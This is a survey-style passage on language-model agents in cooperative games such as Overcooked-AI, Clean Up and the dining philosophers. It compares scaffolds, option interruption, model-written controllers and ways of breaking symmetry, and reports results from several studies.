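*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had already divided the work between a model and a planner, using a frozen model in Overcooked-AI. At each decision, the model receives a text description of the kitchen, writes a short analysis, predicts what its partner will do next and names a skill (the paper's term for an option). A second module, the "verificator", checks whether the skill is possible. If it isn't, the model must check the preconditions, find the one that failed and choose again. Overcooked-AI's built-in controller, which uses best-first search, then produces the moves.

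ProAgent catches an impossible choice after the model has made it, while Mao and Perrault's menu prevents the model from making one. The checks were essential in both systems. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed ProAgent's verificator, the success rate over 100 steps dropped to 20%. Written reasoning also made a large difference. In Cramped Room, ProAgent scored 204 points with both the analysis and the guess about the partner, 184 without the guess, and 100 when it named a skill without writing any reasoning first. The planner handled the movement each time, so the reasoning improved the choice of skill.

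ProAgent was compared with five kinds of trained agent, and each method was paired with all the others. From the first starting position, ProAgent had the highest average score in all five kitchens, ranging from 49.7 points in Forced Coordination to 228.7 in Asymmetric Advantages. From the second, the best trained agent scored slightly higher than ProAgent in Cramped Room and about twice as high in Forced Coordination, with 61.7 points against 31.

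These results are partly due to the controller. The trained agents had to control their own movement, while ProAgent's controller found another route whenever a partner blocked the way. It also moved the agent at random when the model had no clear goal, which broke deadlocks with partners that had fixed habits.

ProAgent did much worse in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026), which tested it in three kitchens (Open, Ring and Forced Coordination) with more varied recipes. Its partners were twelve trained agents, grouped by the jobs they preferred: plating and washing, chopping and potting, or fetching ingredients. In each of the nine combinations of kitchen and group, at least one of two other trained agents, GAMMA and TALENTS, scored higher than ProAgent, although in one case the margin was negligible. Hypothetical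 Minds, another language-model agent, also scored lower.

Using a newer model in ProAgent made little difference. In Open with the first group of partners, ProAgent averaged 732 points with GPT-4o and 629 with GPT-5.2. In Ring with the third group, the scores were 271 and 337. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, and both versions scored almost nothing in Forced Coordination. Neither model is current, but the upgrade should have helped if the model's general ability had been the main limit on its choice of skills. The result suggests that the problem lies in the scaffold, including the way it commits the model to a skill once it has chosen one.

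### Options that run on too long

In Mao and Perrault's scaffold, nothing can interrupt an option. For example, a cook might set out with the third onion for a pot eight tiles away that already holds two. While it walks, its partner, standing next to the pot, drops in another onion. The first cook must still walk to the full pot before it can choose again. A model that chose every step could have turned back as soon as the pot was full.

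Sutton and colleagues worked out what interruption is worth for a single agent. Let V(s) be the value of choosing a new option in state s according to the agent's usual policy. Their rule is to stop option o whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

that is, whenever carrying on is worth less than choosing again. They prove that following this rule never lowers the expected return, and that it raises the return if there is any chance of reaching a state where the rule applies.

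In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open space using options that each lead to one of seven landmarks. It takes 600 steps if it always reaches a landmark before choosing again, and 474 if it may switch earlier and cut corners. The best route with primitive actions takes 425. Interrupting the options therefore removes 126 of the 175 steps they had added.

A cooking agent cannot apply this rule directly, because a frozen language model doesn't supply the value of every option in every state. The proof also assumes that the rules of the world stay the same, but a partner may change its behaviour. The agent therefore needs some other sign that its current option has become pointless.

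Goel and colleagues take that sign from the partner's movements. Their BayesBeliefAgent keeps a probability for each option that the partner might be carrying out, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

b(ψ) ∝ b₀(ψ) · p(a₁ | ψ) · p(a₂ | ψ) · …

Here b₀(ψ) is the prior probability that the partner is carrying out option ψ, and p(a | ψ) is the probability of observing step a if the partner is carrying out ψ. The symbol ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1.

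Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its partner is fetching an onion and a 20% chance that it is fetching a dish. The partner then takes two steps towards the dishes, each with a probability of 0.1 if it wants an onion and 0.8 if it wants a dish. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 for the onion and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 for the dish, so the probability of a dish rises to about 94%. Under the old guess that the partner wanted an onion, the two steps had a probability of only 0.01. If this probability is below a set threshold, the agent drops its own option and asks the language model for a new one. To avoid reacting to every odd step, it does so only if the old guess had been stable and confident and it has not just interrupted itself.

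Goel and colleagues also looked at the decisions where an agent had correctly guessed its partner's option, and counted how often it still chose or continued an option that duplicated the partner's work or did not fit with it. They call this the belief-action gap.

| Measure | Agent | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses about the partner | ProAgent | 78% | 71% | 60% |
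| Correct guesses about the partner | BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| Belief-action gap | ProAgent | 41% | 38% | 47% |
| Belief-action gap | BayesBeliefAgent | 20% | 28% | 42% |

The two agents read their partner equally well, but in Open the one that could interrupt itself acted against its own knowledge half as often. To test whether the interruptions were responsible, Goel and colleagues switched them off but kept the same probabilities in the model's prompt. In Open, the average score fell from 1,533 to 1,190 with the first group of partners and from 1,420 to 1,110 with the third. It fell in eight of the nine settings, though usually by less than the standard deviation. In Ring with the third group, an agent with neither interruptions nor probabilities scored highest, at 607 ± 582. The evidence that interruption helps is fairly good in Open and weak in Ring. In Forced Coordination,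 interruption made no practical difference, because every version averaged less than one delivery.

An agent can also avoid stale options by choosing again very often. In Open with the first group, asking the model for a new plan every ten ticks gave 1,490 points with 43 interruptions per episode. Reacting whenever the partner finished a skill or picked up something useful gave 1,510 points with 169 interruptions. BayesBeliefAgent reached 1,533 points with two interruptions. In a real-time game, each extra call to the model would add a delay.

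*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes a simpler approach, tested in dungeon-exploration games. The agent can use long skills such as exploring or finding the stairs, but code checks the situation after every primitive step. If the character has lost health or an enemy has come within reach, the skill stops and the agent chooses another skill or a lower-level action. In a kitchen game, the code could check whether the target pot still has room. These checks take little compute and need no model of the partner, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

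It is unknown how much Mao and Perrault's agents lost by not interrupting options. In Overcooked-AI the loss was probably small, because options averaged 1.4 ticks and a cook would seldom have been committed for long. Longer walks across a bigger map would increase the loss.

### One cook working while the other waits

A planner and a menu can raise a team's score without the agents learning to work together. Mao and Perrault trained two cooks in Asymmetric Advantages, where each half of the kitchen has everything needed for a soup. One cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later stages, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Neither ever used a counter to pass the other anything. When each cook played alone, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so both had learned the whole recipe.

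Mao and Perrault's figures suggest that their description of the pair as one worker and one idler is a little too strong. Working alone, the busy cook delivered four soups, while the team averaged more than six, so the waiting cook was probably contributing something. The percentages also count choices instead of time, and a wait may be much shorter than a trip to the pot. Mao and Perrault checked this division of roles in only one training run. Still, the score clearly overstated the cooperation, since each cook could deliver soups without the other.

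Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, served as a control. The frozen model delivered nothing, and the trained pair delivered 7.57 soups on average. Each cook delivered none when playing alone, but the layout guarantees that result whatever the cooks have learned, so the evidence for cooperation is the pair's 7.57 deliveries. Those deliveries also show that two agents choosing from a menu can coordinate when the kitchen requires it, at least if they have trained together. BayesBeliefAgent's near-zero scores in its own Forced Coordination kitchen came from a frozen model with partners it had never played with.

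Agents without a language model can also score well while barely cooperating. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), researchers at Arizona State University paired leading trained agents with human players and with models of human players in Overcooked. They measured how much each player relied on the other's actions to reach the shared goal. Reliance was consistently low, even in high-scoring teams, and a higher score did not necessarily mean better teamwork.

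## Having the model write the controller as a program

A model that chooses from a menu still has to respond each time an option ends. Instead, it can write a program before the game starts, and the program then makes every decision during play. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a range of ways to direct a robot with a language model, from choosing one skill at a time to writing a program. The program remains after the episode ends, so its developers can run it again, compare it with an earlier version and edit the part that failed.

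### The loop of writing, playing and revising

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) applies this method to two social dilemmas. A frozen model reads a description of the game and writes a Python function, `policy(env, agent_id)`, which takes the full state of the game and an agent's number and returns one primitive action. A checker rejects programs with forbidden operations, such as reading files, and runs the rest for 50 ticks to catch crashes. If a program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. All the agents then play full episodes with copies of the same program, and the model uses the results to revise it.

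The prompt also supplies helper functions for movement. If an agent is facing west and the shortest path to an apple starts with a step north, `bfs_nearest_apple` searches outwards tile by tile and returns that first step. `direction_to_action` then converts it to "step right", since north is to the right of an agent facing west. The model only has to call the two functions in the right order, so it cannot miscount tiles or mix up directions during play.

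To clean, one program similarly counts the dirty tiles the beam would hit in each of the four directions, turns towards the direction with the most, and fires only once it is facing that way. The frozen Qwen3-4B that kept firing into the sand never made such a check.

Writing the program in advance also removes almost all the decision latency. According to Gallego's follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), simulating 5 to 12 episodes takes about 15 to 30 seconds. An episode of Clean Up with ten agents and 1,000 ticks contains 10,000 decisions, so each decision takes less than a millisecond. One round of writing, testing and revising the program took 22 minutes on average, but this happens before the episode starts.

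### Scores in Gathering and Clean Up

In Gathering, agents collect apples on a map of 38 by 16 tiles with about 120 places where apples grow. An eaten apple returns after 25 ticks. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove a rival for 25 ticks. In this version of Clean Up, an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. It also loses a point each time it fires a separate penalty beam, which takes 50 points from an agent it hits and removes that agent for 25 ticks.

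Both games had ten agents and lasted 1,000 ticks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a first draft and revised it three times, and Gallego repeated each configuration three times. The main measure is efficiency, the team's reward per tick:

U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / H

Here R_i is agent i's total reward, N is the number of agents and H is the length of the episode. An efficiency of 2.75 therefore means 2,750 points for the team, or 275 per agent.

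| Method | Gathering | Clean Up (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, first draft | 1.85 | −1.01 (−7.90 to 0.93) |
| Claude, revised using mean reward | 3.47 | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) |
| Claude, revised using mean reward and social metrics | 3.53 | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Gemini, first draft | 3.71 | 0.45 (−2.32 to 1.28) |
| Gemini, revised using mean reward | 4.58 | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) |
| Gemini, revised using mean reward and social metrics | 4.59 | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |
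| Tabular Q-learner | 0.77 | −0.16 (−0.28 to −0.06) |
| Program that walks to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.10 |

The Q-learner is a simple reinforcement-learning agent that stores the estimated value of each action in a table. The best programs beat it by a wide margin, but the first drafts were often poor. In Clean Up, Claude's first drafts averaged −1.01, even though the prompt included a working example that walks to the nearest apple. That strategy scores 0.10. In the worst case, the agents lost an average of 790 points each. Much of the final performance therefore came from testing and revising the code.

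Gemini's programs left little room for improvement in Gathering. They reached 4.59 apples per tick, and the maximum is about 4.8 if each of the 120 places yields at most one apple every 25 ticks.

### What the programs do, and why more feedback helped

The best Gathering programs divide the map into territories. Each agent owns the tiles it can reach before anyone else, taking walls into account, and collects apples there. If none are ripe, it waits where one will regrow. These programs never fire the beam. A program revised using only the mean reward gave each agent a fixed strip 3.8 columns wide and included rules for chasing and shooting rivals, which wasted actions.

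In Clean Up, the programs differed mainly in how many agents cleaned. With only the mean reward as feedback, the model wrote fixed thresholds for four of the ten agents. Agent 0 cleaned when more than 15% of the river was dirty, agent 5 above 20%, agent 1 above 40% and agent 6 above 45%. The other six never cleaned. With more feedback, the model wrote a program that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose and moved them to positions where each shot would remove the most dirt.

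The additional feedback consisted of four social metrics: efficiency, equality of reward between agents, sustainability (the average tick at which agents earn rewards) and peace (how far agents avoid shooting each other out of the game). Efficiency added nothing new, because with ten agents and 1,000 ticks it is the mean reward divided by 100. Any useful information must have come from the other three metrics or their written definitions.

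Gallego explains the benefit in terms of "feedback aliasing", where two opposite mistakes produce the same score. For example, one team might average 50 points because too few agents clean and the apples run out early, while another averages 50 because too many agents give up reward to clean. The first team needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer, but the mean reward doesn't show this. Low sustainability would point to the first problem, and low equality to the second, because the cleaners lose reward while the others eat.

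This is plausible, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Gemini's scores with and without the social metrics overlap, and each average comes from only three runs. The follow-up also started from a pipeline that used all four metrics, and Gemini averaged 1.93 with it in Clean Up. That is closer to the 1.79 it scored with the mean reward alone than to 2.75. Gallego argues that the metrics made little difference in Gathering because the mean reward already showed what to fix. For Gemini, another reason could be that its programs already scored close to the maximum.

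### Letting a coding agent redesign the loop

In the follow-up, a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked as a coding agent and improved the process of writing programs. It could edit the prompt, the feedback, the helper functions and the number of revisions, and it kept a change only if the resulting programs scored better. Its goal was efficiency in some runs and raising the reward of the worst-off agent in others.

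The table gives averages for Clean Up, with two runs for each goal.

| Model writing the programs | Pipeline | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Redesigned for efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Redesigned for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
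| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Redesigned for efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Redesigned for the worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

The programs written for efficiency always gave the cleaning to the same agents first. Those written for the worst-off agent usually rotated it. In Gemini's best program of this kind, an agent's role depends on

role = (agent number + ⌊tick / 50⌋) mod 10

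and agents with role 1, 4 or 8 clean. Agent 0 starts with role 0 and collects apples, then cleans from tick 50 to tick 99. Over 1,000 ticks, every agent spends 300 ticks on cleaning duty.

The model that wrote the programs got this rotation from its prompt, where the coding agent had put almost the same formula. When the prompt suggested rotation without suitable helper functions, the model wrote programs that mentioned rotation but did not carry it out. The reported scores are somewhat inflated because the coding agent used the same measure to select changes. Average efficiency across all the programs written in the later rounds was about 2.5 to 3.0.

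### How much help the programs had

The programs could read the position of every agent, apple and dirty tile, whereas the agents in earlier sections saw only the tiles near one player. The programs also had path-finding functions and a working example, which those agents lacked. The experiments therefore show that a model can combine reliable movement functions into a strategy, but not that it could have written those functions or coped with a partial view.

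Running one program for all the agents also removes most of the social dilemma. In the efficient Clean Up programs, the worst-off agent lost about 200 points so that the others could eat. An agent acting only for its own reward would have stopped cleaning. Gallego acknowledges that the shared program turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem.

The Q-learner is a weak comparison. In Clean Up, its table covered 11,664 states built from eight hand-chosen features, and it trained for 1,000 episodes, or one million ticks, much less than Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked-AI networks. It scored below the program that only walks to apples. Other learners do better in this kind of game. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents trained to value altruism and fairness earned significantly more than standard learners in a two-player Clean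 Up. The neural networks that Guo and colleagues trained on a shared reward also learned to keep the river clean, but their scores are not comparable because their version has different rules. Networks like these, trained on Gallego's version with the same access to the game state, would be a fairer test.

### Programs that meet unfamiliar partners

A controller can rely on its partner's behaviour if both run the same program, but not if the partner is unfamiliar. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested written controllers with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked-AI. In their method, Co-π-tree, a model writes one set of if-then rules to predict what the partner will do and another to choose the agent's next task. A hand-built planner controls the agent's movement.

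Co-π-tree scored higher than ProAgent in all five kitchens and from both starting positions, but always by less than one standard deviation. Its decisions took 97.1% less time than the average for ProAgent and another agent that calls the model during play. From the second position in Forced Coordination, however, Co-π-tree scored 35.6 points, while the best of the trained agents scored 61.3.

The written predictions did not always help. In six of the ten settings, Co-π-tree scored higher when the rules for choosing a task did not use the predicted behaviour. A fixed set of rules may also fit some partners badly, and the program cannot rewrite itself during the game.

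In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for written programs in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where success depends on spotting patterns in an opponent's moves. Their best programs, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 122.1 on a measure that combines average and worst-case results against 43 opponents. Gemma 3 27B scored 126.0 by predicting the opponent's next move during play.

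### Writing a controller and being one

Neither Clean Up study also tested the model that wrote the program as a player. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 16 one-player text games. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned an average reward of 0.673 when it chose every move itself, 0.745 when code it had written rejected its illegal moves, and 0.870 when a program it had written chose every move. Preventing illegal moves therefore accounted for a little over a third of the program's advantage over the model playing unaided.

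The comparison favours the program because it went through 89 rounds of revision on average, while the player had no comparable practice. GPT-5.2, using extensive reasoning, scored 0.844 as a player, so a good player can come close to a good program. Lou and colleagues consider programs for two-player games much harder to write, because the program has to account for the opponent's strategy.

Language models can state a solution but fail to carry it out, a problem researchers call the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B worked out the right choice in 89% of cases but did not reliably act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three cases in which gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common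 this is, but they show that a model can make a wrong move without misreading the map. Running the model's solution as code avoids this problem because the computer carries out each step exactly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

A program also sets the agent's goals in advance. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), the fast decision model Jev read the state of a simulated household almost perfectly, but being told the next sub-goal still raised its score by 16 points, an improvement that extra facts did not match. In Clean Up, a program supplies a sub-goal at every tick, such as cleaning when it is the agent's turn and otherwise collecting apples in its own area.

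Small models can also write bad controllers. With the original pipeline, Gemma 4 26B wrote a Clean Up program whose agents kept firing the cleaning beam and collected no apples. Each agent lost 1,000 points, and efficiency was −10.0. This resembles the frozen Qwen3-4B's play, but here the mistake was in the strategy the model had written. After the coding agent redesigned the prompts, feedback and helper functions, Gemma's programs reached an efficiency of 1.71, so the original scaffold accounted for much of the failure.

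It is unclear why a larger model might play poorly when it can write a program that plays well. When playing, the model may lack the full game state, the movement functions or the chance to practise, or it may apply a rule inconsistently over thousands of decisions. To separate these causes, researchers could have one model play Clean Up with the same information, helper functions and feedback from earlier attempts that it receives when writing a program. In a stepped game, any remaining gap between the model's play and its program's would suggest that the model struggles to make the same kind of decision repeatedly.

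## Collisions, blocked corridors and identical choices

A move that is right for one agent can still fail because another agent chooses the same tile. In most of these games the agents choose at the same time, so an agent cannot work out its partner's next move from a menu of options or a good route.

*MASTraceBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of language models, includes a robot task whose instructions describe two basic conflicts. Two robots conflict if they end a tick in the same position or if they swap positions, which would take them through each other. A robot that has reached its goal stays there and blocks the others.

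When agents' moves conflict, one path-finding benchmark rejects the plan, while other games give priority to one agent, such as the one with the lower number. In Overcooked-AI, a cook who would collide with something doesn't move. The cooks then see almost the same kitchen at the next tick, and if they make the same choices again, they can block each other until the episode ends.

### Two cooks in a corridor

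Suppose two cooks meet head-on in the north lane of a corridor that also has a south lane. At each tick, each cook picks a lane. If they pick different lanes, they pass. If both pick north, they push against each other, and if both pick south, they step sideways together and are face to face again.

A path planner doesn't necessarily help. If it ignores the partner, it keeps sending its cook straight ahead. If it treats the partner as a fixed obstacle, it finds a way round through the south lane, but the partner's planner finds the same way. Both cooks step south, block each other again, and step back north. In a corridor one tile wide, this second kind of planner finds no route.

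Let q be the probability that a cook picks north, and suppose the cooks choose independently. They pass if one picks north and the other south, so for each try

P(pass) = 2q(1 − q)

and the average number of tries is 1 / (2q(1 − q)). Two identical deterministic cooks have q = 0 or q = 1 and never pass. Two cooks who pick a lane at random have q = 0.5, so they pass with probability one half per try, after two tries on average. The chance that they are still stuck after five tries is about 3%. Language models usually fall between these extremes, because they sample their answers with some randomness but can have strong preferences. With q = 0.95, passing takes between 10 and 11 tries on average.

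Identical rules don't always cause a block. If both cooks keep to their own right, they take different lanes because they face opposite ways. The one walking east takes the south lane and the one walking west takes the north lane, so they pass immediately.

This example shows the difference between two failures that can look the same in a score. A path-finding error is a bad route for one agent, such as a route into a wall, and it would remain if the partner left the kitchen. When agents fail to break symmetry, each agent's move is reasonable by itself, but the moves conflict. To tell the two failures apart, a researcher can replay the scene without the partner, or let the agents choose in turn so that each sees the other's move. Synchronous actions, by contrast, require the agents to make the same choice.

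### Path finding for several agents

In multi-agent path finding, each agent must get from its start tile to its goal tile without conflicting with another agent. The usual aim is to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last agent arrives. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long outdated, on this task.

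One model chose the next step for every agent. The prompt listed the moves open to each agent, and a checker written in ordinary code reported any collision so the model could try again. A run failed if the plan exceeded three times the optimal length or the model gave five invalid answers in a row for one step. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, with five scenarios per setting.

| Map | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
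|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 8 by 8 tiles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Rooms, 32 by 32 tiles | 100 | 80 | 20 | – |
| Maze, 32 by 32 tiles | 0 | – | – | – |

When the model had to write the whole plan at once, it almost always failed, even with two agents on the empty map.

Chen and colleagues found that 77% of the failures came from agents moving back and forth in one area, and the rest from very long detours. They give three causes:

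- **Limited context.** On large maps, the conversation reached the limit on its length every 7 to 10 steps and had to restart. The model then forgot where the agents had been and sent them back into the same dead ends.
- **Poor understanding of obstacles.** With four agents on the room map, the model succeeded in 80% of runs when the prompt drew the map in characters, 60% when it listed the obstacles' coordinates and 20% when it included an image. With five scenarios, the gap between 80% and 60% is a single run.
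- **Weak reasoning.** The model could not reliably tell whether a list of positions contained a duplicate, so it often needed the checker to find a collision.

The back-and-forth movement resembles the two cooks changing lanes together, but it probably had a different cause. A single model chose every move, so the agents were not independently making the same choice. Forgetting and misread walls fit the evidence better, particularly in the maze, where two agents on a large map would seldom meet. These are path-finding errors, but the results cover only runs with two or more agents, so they do not show whether one agent alone would have got through.

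Another of the paper's examples does involve symmetry. Two agents start diagonally next to each other, and every pair of shortest routes collides. The best solution is for one agent to wait one tick, which gives a makespan of 5. GPT-4 Turbo first moved both agents to the same tile, detected the collision and then sent them in different directions, one away from its goal, which gave a makespan of 6. The model could break the symmetry because it controlled both agents.

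*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) still describes language models as poor at this task. It supplements the language model with a neural algorithmic reasoner, a network that learns to imitate the steps of a classical algorithm.

### One model moving both cooks

*Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in Overcooked-AI in which one model, GPT-4 Turbo, chose primitive actions for both cooks. This should help a great deal if collisions between independent agents were the main obstacle in a narrow kitchen.

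The researchers made the task easier than usual. The cooks had to deliver only one soup, which needed two ingredients and two ticks of cooking. They had 20 ticks to do this in Cramped Room and 25 in Forced Coordination. The researchers tested four existing prompting methods, each of which saw the whole kitchen, planned for both cooks and received feedback when a move failed. None of the methods delivered a soup in any of ten runs in either kitchen.

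The more likely causes of these zeros are problems that can stop a single cook, such as wrong turns and steps in the wrong order, together with a tight time limit. Two agents choosing alike cannot explain the zeros, since one model chose for both. Collisions alone cannot explain them either, because the methods also failed in Forced Coordination, where the cooks cannot collide.

The researchers' own method, ReAd, succeeded in 40% of runs in Cramped Room and 30% in Forced Coordination. It adds a critic, a neural network that scores each proposed pair of moves before the cooks carry it out:

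score = Q(s, a) − Q(s, w) / γ

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the cooks take the pair of moves a in state s, w means both cooks wait, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If waiting leaves the kitchen unchanged, Q(s, w) / γ is the value of the current state, so a positive score means the moves improve on it. (This is only approximately true while a soup is cooking, because waiting brings the soup closer to being ready.) If the score is too low, the model has to propose another pair, up to 15 times per tick.

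The critic is part of the scaffold, and in Overcooked-AI it learned from games in which a person controlled the cooks. Zhang and colleagues used about 128 recorded games for Cramped Room and 2,048 for Forced Coordination. The improvement shows that GPT-4 Turbo could use good advice about single moves, but much of the knowledge behind that advice came from people.

Even with the critic, the average length of all runs in Cramped Room was 18.9 ticks, which implies that the successful ones took about 17 of the 20 ticks available. A few wasted moves could therefore turn a success into a failure.

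### The dining philosophers

A test of whether agents can break symmetry should have no walls or routes, only a choice of actions. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) does this with the dining philosophers, a puzzle Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each tick, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down any forks it holds, or wait. After a meal, both forks return to the table automatically.

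If all the agents take the fork on the same side, each holds one fork and none can eat. This deadlock ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 30 ticks. Each agent sees only its own state and whether its two forks are free.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in deadlock with five philosophers, based on 20 episodes per condition for the first three models and 30 for the rest. None of the models is current.

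| Player | All choose at once | All choose at once, with messages | Choose in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 65 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 60 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 93 | 0 |
| Random actions | 13 | – | 0 |

When agents chose simultaneously, every model deadlocked more often than a player acting at random, though the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok still produced more meals, about 0.45 per tick each, compared with 0.30 for random play.

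Hasan and BusiReddyGari blame "convergent reasoning", in which the agents reach the same plan separately. In one episode with three philosophers, every GPT-5.2 agent decided that a consistent order would prevent trouble and took its right fork. A convention was a sensible idea, and "keep right" does separate two cooks who face each other in a corridor, but "right fork first" leaves every philosopher at a round table with only one fork. Seating different models at the same table would test the explanation further, because their preferences should coincide less often.

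The first version of the paper also reported a 95% deadlock rate for GPT-5.2 with three philosophers, but random play deadlocked in roughly 60% of the three-player episodes. If N philosophers each take a random fork at the first tick, the chance that all choose the same side is 2 × (1/2)^N, which is 25% for three philosophers and about 6% for five. The revised version omits the three-philosopher condition because its deadlock rate is weak evidence of an agent's strategy. With ten philosophers, the deadlock rates fell to 10% for Gemini and 17% for Llama.

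Choosing in turn eliminated deadlocks for three of the five models but not for Claude or Grok. The researchers suggest that these two models tended to wait by default when they acted in turn. A philosopher who waits while holding one fork keeps it from a neighbour, so a deadlock can still form one fork at a time. Taking a first fork only when both are free would prevent this, because the last philosopher needed to complete a deadlock would find only one fork free and leave it. Claude's failures when choosing in turn are therefore better described as a poor policy than as a failure to break symmetry.

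Messages did not help much in this form. Each agent sent its message together with its action, so its neighbours read the plan only after the agent had acted. GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose sharply with messages, and its actions matched its stated intentions only 29% of the time. The other models' deadlock rates changed too little to support a conclusion from so few episodes.

### Remedies and where they belong

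The revised version of DPBench tests several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash with five philosophers choosing at once. Each changed condition had 20 episodes, except the one with a single round of messages, which had 30.

| Change to the default set-up | Deadlocks (%) | Meals per tick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.15 |
| Remove the instruction to coordinate | 100 | 0.00 |
| Show the last five ticks | 90 | 0.27 |
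| One round of messages, sent with the action | 87 | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0 | 0.56 |
| Ask the agent to predict its neighbours | 5 | 0.59 |
| Ask the agent to wait sometimes | 0 | 0.28 |
| Even numbers take the right fork first, odd numbers the left | 0 | 0.73 |

The same frozen model almost stopped reaching deadlocks once the prompt or the timing of the messages changed, so its failures came largely from the scaffold. However, the prompts provided much of the answer. The odd-even rule is a complete solution that the model only has to follow, and the request to predict the neighbours comes with advice to wait if everyone is likely to grab a fork. The default prompt already explained deadlock and told the agents to avoid it, but that wasn't enough for Gemini to find a working convention. These results don't show whether the other four models would have improved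 as much.

A **priority rule** such as the odd-even one produced the most meals but divided them unequally, with a fairness score of 0.41, where 1 means equal shares. Rotating the priorities could correct this, as the Clean Up programs rotated the cleaners. In a corridor, the cook with the lower number could go first while the other backs out. The rule needs code or a prompt that numbers the agents, and it works only if both players follow it, so it won't work with a human player who doesn't know it.

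**Randomization** needs no agreement between agents. Carroll and colleagues implement it in code with a rule that forces a random action after three ticks in one place, which works on trained policies as well as language models. Randomization works poorly unless the random choices last long enough. Suppose one cook must back out of a narrow corridor for three tiles while the other advances. If both choose again between advancing and retreating at every tick, the chance that they manage this in the first three ticks is 2 × (1/4)³, or 1 in 32. If each chooses once and keeps to that choice, the chance is 1 in 2.

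Turn-taking lets an agent see its partner's move, but it also changes the game and can be slow. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.12 meals per tick when the philosophers acted in turn, about a quarter of its rate when all acted at once. Several rounds of discussion before each move keep the choices simultaneous but require many more calls to the model.

A **central planner** avoids independent choices. If it is a language model, its path-finding errors remain, as the GPT-4 Turbo experiments show. If it is ordinary code, it can plan one cook's route first, then plan the other's around the positions the first cook will occupy at each tick. It can therefore calculate when the corridor will be free, which a planner that treats the other cook as a fixed obstacle cannot do. Chen and colleagues point out that software able to resolve the conflicts has already solved the path-finding task, so its success doesn't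 measure the model's ability. In a cooking game, the language model can still decide what each cook should do.

Agents can also avoid some conflicts before moving by choosing different destinations. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), agents using GPT-4.1 divided goals on a grid among themselves without a central planner. When given structured prompts and explicit numerical information, they finished almost as quickly as they would have with an optimal assignment. Two cooks who choose different pots may still meet in the corridor, so they also need one of the other remedies.

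## Decisions that arrive late when the game does not wait

Two cooks who discuss every move can avoid blocking each other, but only if the game pauses while they talk, as a stepped game does.

*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains that a real-time game can have the same rules and rewards as a game that waits for the agent, but the agent's thinking uses up part of a real-time episode.

While an agent is still deciding, the game treats it as taking no action at every tick. By the time it acts, the situation it was responding to may no longer exist.

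*The World Won't Wait* measures "action age", the time from an observation to when the resulting action takes effect. This can be longer than the model's response time, because a finished answer may have to wait for the next tick. In one of its Snake games, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. At tick 201, turning left was safe. The model took 824 milliseconds to choose that turn, and by then the snake had moved one tile further down. It turned left there and hit a deadly decoy.

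### Converting thinking time into ticks

Researchers can include this delay without running the game live. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* times each decision and converts it into ticks:

ticks lost = ⌈decision time × ticks per second⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The simulator advances by that many ticks while the agent stands still, and then carries out the chosen action.

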